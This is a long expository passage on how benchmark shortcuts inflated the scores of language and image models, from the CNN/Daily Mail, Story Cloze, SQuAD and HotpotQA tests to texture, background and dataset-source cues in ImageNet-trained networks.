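Early tests had at most a few hundred passages, too few to train a neural network. In 2015 researchers at the AI company DeepMind found a way to make questions automatically. They used articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which came with bullet-point summaries, and blanked out one name in a bullet point. The task was to work out which name from the article was missing. This produced about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 880,000 from the Daily Mail. Software also replaced the names with numbered codes, so that a program could not answer using outside information about a famous person.

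Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader needed to answer them. They then counted how many of each kind their own neural network got right.

| What the answer takes | Questions | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the words next to the blank in the article | 13 | 13 |
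| Recognising a paraphrase of the question in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would do, because the software had mixed up the names | 8 | 3 |
| Unclear, or too hard for a person | 17 | 1 |

The articles had about 30 sentences each, but only two of the 100 questions in the sample required more than one sentence to answer. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as about 7%. A person could not confidently answer a quarter of the questions. A perfect reader would therefore score about 75%, plus some lucky guesses, and the network already scored 73.6% on the full CNN test set. Chen and colleagues concluded that better methods of understanding language could raise scores on this test only slightly.

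They also built a simpler program that scored each name on eight hand-chosen features, such as how often it appeared and whether its neighbouring words matched those next to the blank. It got 67.9% of the CNN test questions right, more than any single neural network before theirs.

Recognising a paraphrase is part of reading, so the network wasn't necessarily using a shortcut. But people came to believe the score showed that a program understood news articles, when getting that score mostly required matching a question to one sentence.

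### Story endings that gave themselves away

The Story Cloze Test was meant to require common sense. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote five-sentence stories. Other workers saw only the first four sentences of a story and wrote two new endings, one right and one wrong. A program had to pick the right one. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) said that any model that did well would show "some level of deeper story understanding".

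They had reasons for confidence. The same worker wrote both endings for a story, so a program could not exploit differences between writers. They also tried nine simple methods, and all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a simple classifier without the first four sentences of each story. It used the length of an ending, short runs of characters, and short runs of words with most content words replaced by labels such as "noun" or "verb", so it could learn a good deal about style but little about plot. It classified 64.5% of individual endings correctly. For the actual test, they compared the two endings of each story, and if the classifier gave both the same label, they reversed the one with lower confidence. This raised the score to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best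 published result. Cai, Tu and Gimpel, working separately in the same year, got 72.5% from the endings alone.

One story in the test is about Ramona, who dislikes her job and arranges an interview for another. The right ending is "She was offered the new job at a higher salary," and the wrong one is "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore." Wrong endings in the test more often began with a name and contained a negation, while right endings used more pronouns. As in SNLI, each cue was weak by itself. Right endings, for example, averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47.

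Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writing an incoherent ending puts people in a different state of mind, somewhat as lying does, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the quickest way to spoil a story is to deny what should happen next.

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, provide some evidence that programs given the whole story also relied on these cues. They collected new stories and had workers edit each real ending into a wrong one, which kept the two closer in length and wording. Their own endings-only classifier fell from 71.5% to 64.4%. The best published system, which used the order of events and the changing mood of the story, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. A system that followed the stories should not have scored below one given only the endings. The new stories may have been harder for programs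 in other ways, but people scored 100% on both versions.

### Arguments judged without the argument

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a similar format. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

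*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that some simple neural models did no better than guessing on the task, and took this as a sign that a program could not solve it "by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). The best of 20 runs scored 77%, only about three points below the average for people without training in the task, and the median was 71.2%. The result still surprised Niven and Kao, because the items don't explain background facts, such as what a monopoly is or that Google is a search engine.

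They looked for words that gave the answer away, and measured each word in two ways. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% over the whole dataset. Someone who always chose the warrant with "not", and guessed when the word was no help, would be right this often:

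0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% = 57%

On the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, and the same calculation gives less than 52%. So "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao found other useful words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and noticed that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did. It had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use something else.

When BERT saw only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%, compared with 77% on the full input. Niven and Kao argue that cues in the reasons and claims account for the six-point difference, since adding the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two. This argument is shaky because it relies on the luckiest runs. Adding the reasons lowered the median score from 67.5% to 57.4%.

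Their other experiment is much more convincing. For each test item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the right answer switched. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the fitting warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% in its best run and about 50% in the median one. Unfamiliar claims probably don't explain the low scores, because the negated versions of most claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset.

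Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of what it learned from this dataset, which had only 1,210 training items, but the same model might have learned more from better data. The failure of a simple baseline is also little evidence that a test has no shortcuts. The researchers who built this test, and those who built Story Cloze, had tried simple models, found no shortcut, and concluded that none existed.

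### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the logic of the hypothesis-only baseline to five reading datasets. In one version, they effectively removed the question by pairing each passage with a question from a different item. In another, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained existing models on these versions.

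Their datasets included CNN and three others with ordinary text. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a book, and the program fills in a word missing from the next sentence. In Who-did-What, it fills in a person's name missing from a news report, using a second report of the same events. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where it gives a score that includes partial credit.

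| Dataset | Possible answers per item | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 3.5 on average | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 26 on average | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | Any stretch of the paragraph | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On Who-did-What, a model that was not given the question chose the right person more than half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people, since this dataset left the names visible. The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 sets of questions made from templates. On 14 of them, a model given only the passage was right more than half the time.

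Kaushik and Lipton also report that a model given only the last of the 20 sentences in a Children's Book Test passage often scored about as well as it did with all 20. This is less impressive than it sounds, because for missing names the model scored only about 23% either way, while the stronger model in the table scored 74.9% with the full passage. The weaker model made so little use of the passage that removing most of it made little difference.

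SQuAD did best in these tests, and Kaushik and Lipton called it "unusually carefully-designed". It did well partly because a program has to copy the answer out of the paragraph, so it can do almost nothing without the real one. But SQuAD also had a cue that these tests missed because, like the code words of Feng and colleagues, it depended on both parts of the input together.

### Answer type and word overlap in SQuAD

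Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer to each is a stretch of text in the paragraph. The test has two scores, which *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced it, defines. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the workers' answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. If P is the share of the program's words that are in the worker's answer, and R is the share of the worker's words that are in the program's answer, then:

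F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a program answers "monsoon trough" and the worker's answer was "movement of the monsoon trough", which has four words if "the" is left out. Both of the program's words are in the worker's answer, so P is 1. They make up two of the worker's four words, so R is 0.5. The program gets an F1 of 0.67 for this question and an exact match of zero.

Because the answer is always in the paragraph, a program can find it by elimination. If the question begins with "What city", only the cities in the paragraph are candidates, and the most likely is the one surrounded by words from the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, cite Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, who argued that this is enough for many SQuAD questions. To find out whether models relied on such patterns, Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of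 each paragraph. It contained a candidate of the right type and many words like those in the question, but it did not answer the question.

One of their paragraphs is about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph states that John Elway won that game at 38. Jia and Liang built their extra sentences in four steps:

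1. Software changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with others that people use in similar contexts. In this case 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. It picks a false answer of the right type from a fixed list. For a person, the false answer is Jeff Dean.
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
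4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The finished sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It concerns a different man and a different game, and gives a jersey number instead of an age. Even so, it changed the answer of BiDAF, one of the stronger models of the time, from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

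Shared words can't fully explain this mistake, because the sentence about Elway contains both "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" and the new one contains neither. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, and the software in step 1 used this same kind of similarity to choose its replacements. So "37" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" were probably almost as good a match for the model as "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII".

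Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions. In one version, they added an approved sentence chosen at random. In the other, they tried every approved sentence, up to five for each question, and kept the one that gave the worst result. The table shows average F1 scores.

| | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
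| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

For the four models studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors in the worst-case version were answers taken from the added sentence. BiDAF's correct answers also depended partly on matching words, since it was more likely to stay correct when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Among the questions it kept getting right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with that paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

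### Whether the added sentence is fair

One could reasonably object that these sentences are traps. Wikipedia paragraphs don't normally end with a remark about an imaginary football game, and the training data had not prepared the models for one. If the sentences were confusing or changed the right answer, the models' errors would mean little.

Jia and Liang read 100 of the examples on which BiDAF had failed and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question. When the added sentence was chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the models lost about 29. People's larger drop in the worst-case version is mostly a result of the method, because with up to five attempts at each question, somebody is likely to slip at least once. People chose something from the added sentence in only 27.3% of their new errors.

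Lack of training on paragraphs with added sentences was not the main reason the models failed. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on such paragraphs, its F1 on the worst-case test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

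A model that changes its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean may still have used some of the paragraph's meaning to find Elway, so the drop in score doesn't measure how many answers came from word matching alone. The worst-case score of 36.4 also overstates how much an ordinary irrelevant sentence would hurt a model. For someone who only needs answers from unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs, the original score is the relevant one. But the added sentences are a fair test of the larger claim that the models could read, because a reader has to notice when a sentence is about something else.

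### The reports of January 2018

Half a year after Jia and Liang's paper, two companies announced that their models had beaten people on SQuAD. Fortune reported Alibaba's result under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and Alibaba's own news site ran *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading".

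The claim was based on the exact match score. Alibaba's model scored 82.440 and Microsoft's scored 82.650, compared with 82.304 for people. These leads amount to between one and four questions in a thousand.

SQuAD's human score was calculated by taking one crowdworker's answer to each question and scoring it against other workers' answers, not by giving a reading test to people who were trying their best. The SQuAD paper reports 77.0 for exact match by this method, and the official ranking later used 82.304. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the instructions advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes, at a rate of $9 an hour, which comes to 24 seconds and six cents per question.

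The makers also found that most mismatches between workers were over inessential words, as with the monsoon trough, so an exact match score of 82 doesn't mean that people misunderstood 18% of the questions. A model trained on many thousands of examples could gain points by learning how much of a phrase workers usually selected. On F1, which penalizes such differences less, people scored 91.2, and models did not pass that score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

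What the models had matched in January was how often one hurried worker picked exactly the same words as another, on questions whose answers were always in a short paragraph in front of them. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, made the point about the paragraph within weeks and described the result as an academic milestone rather than a practical one. (Jia and Liang had tested older models, so their figures don't show how badly the two new ones would have done with an added sentence.)

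In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph. A second version, released in June 2018, added more than 50,000 similar questions that had none, so a program also had to recognise when not to answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) reports an F1 of 66.3 for the best model on this version and 89.5 for people. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. On the original SQuAD, a model of similar design had been only about five points behind people. By March 2019 the best model had reached the human score on the new version too.

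### Two documents needed, one used

HotpotQA, released in 2018, was meant to make models connect separate pieces of text. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Two are supposed to be necessary for the answer, and the other eight are distractors that software chose for their similarity to the question.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT to read each paragraph separately, produce an answer and estimate how likely the paragraph was to contain one, then gave the answer from the paragraph with the highest estimate. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best competing model. The competitors' scores were therefore poor evidence that they had used a second paragraph.

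One question is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in Congo protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from its question word, the model still scored 52.1.

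Graduate students also answered 200 "bridge" questions, in which something named in one of two necessary paragraphs leads to the other. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4, while a different group, who were missing one of those two, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example, and 26 contained more information than was needed to find the answer. A single sentence was enough to answer 8 more, and the remaining 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers. HotpotQA's other questions, which compare two things, were a better test. On those that clearly needed both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first, the model did little better than chance.

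Min and colleagues tried to fix this with better distractors, choosing paragraphs that their model was especially likely to mistake for the right one. Its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, then recovered to 60.1 after training on paragraphs chosen in the same way. The model still read one paragraph at a time and had no way to combine them, so even with the new distractors, most of the score evidently didn't depend on combining paragraphs.

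### Later tests and current models

*MuSiQue* (2021) tried to solve the problem by joining single-step questions into chains, so that each later question depended on the answer to an earlier one, and selecting combinations that were expected to require every step. Researchers still use the dataset. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) used 2,417 of its questions, with two to four steps each, to test a method in which a model answers the parts in order and carries each answer forward.

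The older tests have little left to measure. By 2020 the best models had F1 scores of 95.4 on the original SQuAD and 93.0 on its second version, both above the human scores. The low scores on Jia and Liang's added sentences, like those on HANS, don't show how well today's models would do. A current model may also answer a chain of questions without following every link, because it already knows the last answer or can find it in one paragraph. Researchers can check for both by withholding the paragraphs or supplying them one at a time.

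## Texture, background and source marks in image recognition

An image-recognition program has to name the object in a photograph. People choose what to photograph and from which angle, and the makers of a dataset choose where to look for pictures and how to store them. These choices leave patterns that help predict the label, even though nobody creates the photographs to fit a label, as workers did when they wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Researchers have found programs that relied on an object's surface texture, its background, or marks unrelated to the scene.

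### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011) gave an early warning in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, with a game they called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known datasets to tell which dataset a picture came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only have guessed, with 8% accuracy. It reached 39% on new pictures, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

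The datasets' different aims explain part of this, since some consisted mostly of whole scenes and others of single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

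They also trained programs, each on one dataset, to find pictures containing a car, and tested each program on six datasets. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a program ranks pictures with a car above those without one.

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
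| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |

The program trained on Caltech-101 had by far the best score on its own dataset but scored 70 points lower on the others. Bias can't explain all of such a drop, because some datasets are harder than others. When the task was to find people instead of cars, the program trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), presumably because two of them were much easier.

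Later datasets were far larger and drew on many more sources. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp come from the wider web. A modern network named the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters got 72.4%.

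Liu and He ruled out memorisation by splitting YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. They also tried to remove technical traces, such as those left by file compression, by blurring the pictures, adding noise, distorting the colours or lowering the resolution. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that the network was using more than such traces.

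Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that these controls had not fully removed traces of the pictures' original sizes. Those sizes tend to differ between the three datasets, and resizing every picture to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. The researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-made patterns measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the patterns measured 640 by 640 pixels, a typical size in CC, the networks most often chose CC.

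They also resized a copy of each real picture to 224 by 224 pixels and back, and subtracted it from the original. Networks trained on the remainder named the dataset correctly 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than with the pictures themselves. (The remainder probably includes some fine detail of the scene, such as sharp edges, so this doesn't isolate the resizing marks completely.)

Finally, they sorted the pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset names. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that the datasets hardly differ in content. That conclusion is too strong, because grouping picks out whatever varies most, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss a smaller but consistent difference. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, although it may also have used leftover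 marks of resizing. When they resized the pictures in two steps to weaken the marks, networks still scored 68% to 72%. Resizing therefore seems to account for a good part of the 84.7%, but not all of it.

A network's ability to recognise where a picture came from becomes a problem when a label is much more common in one source than in another, as in some collections of chest X-rays.

### Recognising objects from small patches

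Many researchers assumed that networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. The best-known benchmark for this ability was ImageNet, which in its usual form asks for one of 1,000 labels for each photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested whether a network needs the overall shape at all. They built networks called BagNets, which work as follows:

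1. The network examines one small square patch of the picture at a time and gives the patch a score for each of the 1,000 labels.
2. It averages these scores over all N patches.
3. It chooses the label with the highest average.

For a label c, the score of the whole picture is therefore:

score(c) = (1/N) · Σ evidence(c, patchᵢ)

A BagNet sums the evidence from individual patches, so their arrangement makes no difference. A picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

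A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the test pictures. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, its accuracy was 80.5%, as good as that of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012.

The patches with the highest scores show how this was possible. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the photograph. For book jackets they showed lettering, so text on T-shirts and websites misled the network.

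A BagNet is like a hypothesis-only baseline in that it lacks part of the input, in this case the arrangement of the parts of a picture. Its score therefore doesn't show that an ordinary network relies on small patches. Brendel and Bethge found some evidence that VGG-16, a widely used network, does rely on them. They scrambled pictures to keep the local patterns but destroy the overall shape, which made the task much harder for people. VGG-16 still scored 79.4% on the scrambled pictures, compared with 90.1% on the intact ones. Deeper and more accurate networks made more use of how distant parts of a picture fit together.

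### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ordinary networks by making shape and texture disagree. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images at the time.) They made the pictures in four steps:

1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals these were mostly skin or fur. For manufactured objects they were often crowds of the object, such as many bottles side by side.
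2. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
3. They combined an object and a texture by style transfer, a method that adjusts a picture until its layout matches one image and its small-scale patterns match another.
4. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. In the analysis they left out the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

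Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. (The study had 97 observers in all, spread over nine experiments.) Geirhos and colleagues then calculated what researchers now call the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

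People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) give the full breakdown for their own ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It chose the shape for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture for 48.4% and something else for the remaining 40%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. A low shape bias therefore doesn't mean that the network chose the texture for all the other pictures.

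### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to test whether a network could learn to use shape instead of texture. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the picture's original label. A repainted dog might have the brushwork of a landscape or a portrait, so its texture no longer helped identify it, but its outline mostly remained.

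They trained and tested BagNets on both datasets. The table shows how often the right label was among the top five guesses, in percent.

| Network | What it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | The whole picture | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0 | 10.0 |

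Small patches were nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures, but not the repainted versions. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got only 16.4% of the repainted pictures right, whereas one trained on repainted pictures got 82.6% of the ordinary ones right. Training on repainted pictures also raised its shape bias in the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was the same in both cases, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

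Adding the repainted pictures to the training data also helped. A ResNet-50 trained on both repainted and ordinary ImageNet pictures, and then on ordinary ones alone, got the label right with its first choice for 76.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. When Geirhos and colleagues used it in a system for locating objects in another dataset, the system's score rose from 70.7 to 75.1.

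Their figures only partly support another idea of theirs, which was that relying on shape made networks more robust to damaged pictures because noise or snow disturbs a texture more than an outline. On a standard test with 15 kinds of damage, training on ordinary and repainted pictures together reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But training on repainted pictures alone, which produced the strong preference for shape, gave a score of 77.3, slightly worse than ordinary training. That network coped better with noise and worse with most kinds of blur. The greater variety of pictures in the combined training may explain the improvement just as well as reliance on shape does.

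### The effect of cropping and colour

Hermann and colleagues investigated which part of ordinary training leads networks to prefer texture. They first checked whether shape was harder for a network to learn. One of their tests used large letters made of many small copies of a different letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so in that test the difficulty of learning shape could not explain the preference.

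A more likely cause was the way researchers prepare the training pictures. In ordinary ImageNet training, software cuts a random piece out of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a piece may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cut out the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then returned to random pieces and added other changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it, and the last column shows how often the network's first guess was right.

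| Change to the training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Pieces of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Changes applied to more pictures | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The final network relied mostly on shape, without being trained on any repainted pictures. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. But it lost 5.5 points on ImageNet, so someone who wanted the best ImageNet score would have had little reason to train it this way.

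Even the networks that classified images by texture encoded information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape category of a cue-conflict picture 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. ResNet-50 encoded a good deal of information about shape, but this had little effect on its answers.

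### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the cue-conflict experiment itself. They find three faults in its design:

- The texture images brought colours and pieces of shape with them. A boat with the texture of chairs, for example, can contain parts of chairs.
- The texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. A network that adds up evidence from all over the picture would get more of it for the texture.
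- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

The original study somewhat supports the second criticism. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside an object's outline and left the rest of the picture white, which weakened the networks' preference for texture. The third criticism is harder to assess because people used the same icons in all versions of the test.

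Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one it needs for ordinary pictures. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet pictures and measured how much accuracy 20 people and a range of networks kept. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into 9 tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, meaning the outlines of parts, they shuffled 36 tiles. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

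| | Texture reduced | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with their captions | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

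The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare because the two changes were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured the effects of similar settings and found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also damages small patches, because each tile is about 37 pixels wide and only around 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches in a picture lie completely inside one tile. The shuffling would therefore disturb a BagNet too, even though a BagNet ignores how the parts of an object fit together.

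Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods weaken cues without removing them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the tiles. They also note that modern training sometimes includes similar distortions, which may explain some of the newer networks' advantage.

### Common ground on texture

Both sets of results fit the view that the standard networks of the 2010s relied on small-scale detail more than people do. Whether that detail is texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, but each bottle in it has an outline that Burgert and colleagues could count as local shape.

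The two sides can also agree that convolutional networks do not have to work this way. Training on different pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a modern training method raised the accuracy it kept after the 36-tile shuffle from 28% to 62%. Results for older networks are therefore weak evidence about newer ones. Among the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people.

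Some researchers still describe the bias as a fixed property of these networks, including Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*. They compared a standard network with a version modified to take in larger areas of the picture. The modified network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate at telling dog breeds apart. The modification itself may have caused part of that loss, but breeds often differ in their coats, so texture can be a good cue.

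Models fail the cue-conflict test on images that occur only in the laboratory, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Their dependence on fine detail matters in ordinary use when that detail is missing or damaged, as in drawings and noisy pictures.

### Backgrounds

Unlike texture, the background is not part of the object. To measure how much networks use it, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, in *Noise or Signal*. Networks trained only on the backgrounds, with the objects removed, got about 40% to 50% of the test pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing.

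To find out whether networks trained on complete pictures rely on this cue, Xiao and colleagues also cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background came from another picture of the same class in one version and from a picture of a random class in the other. Cutting and pasting leaves visible traces in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of an unsuitable background. The table gives accuracies in percent for two copies of ResNet-50.

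| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The copy trained on the nine classes depended much more on backgrounds than the copy trained on ImageNet, although the two were almost equally accurate on the original pictures. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why. They tested whether ImageNet's larger number of pictures or its finer labels caused the difference, and found no evidence for either.

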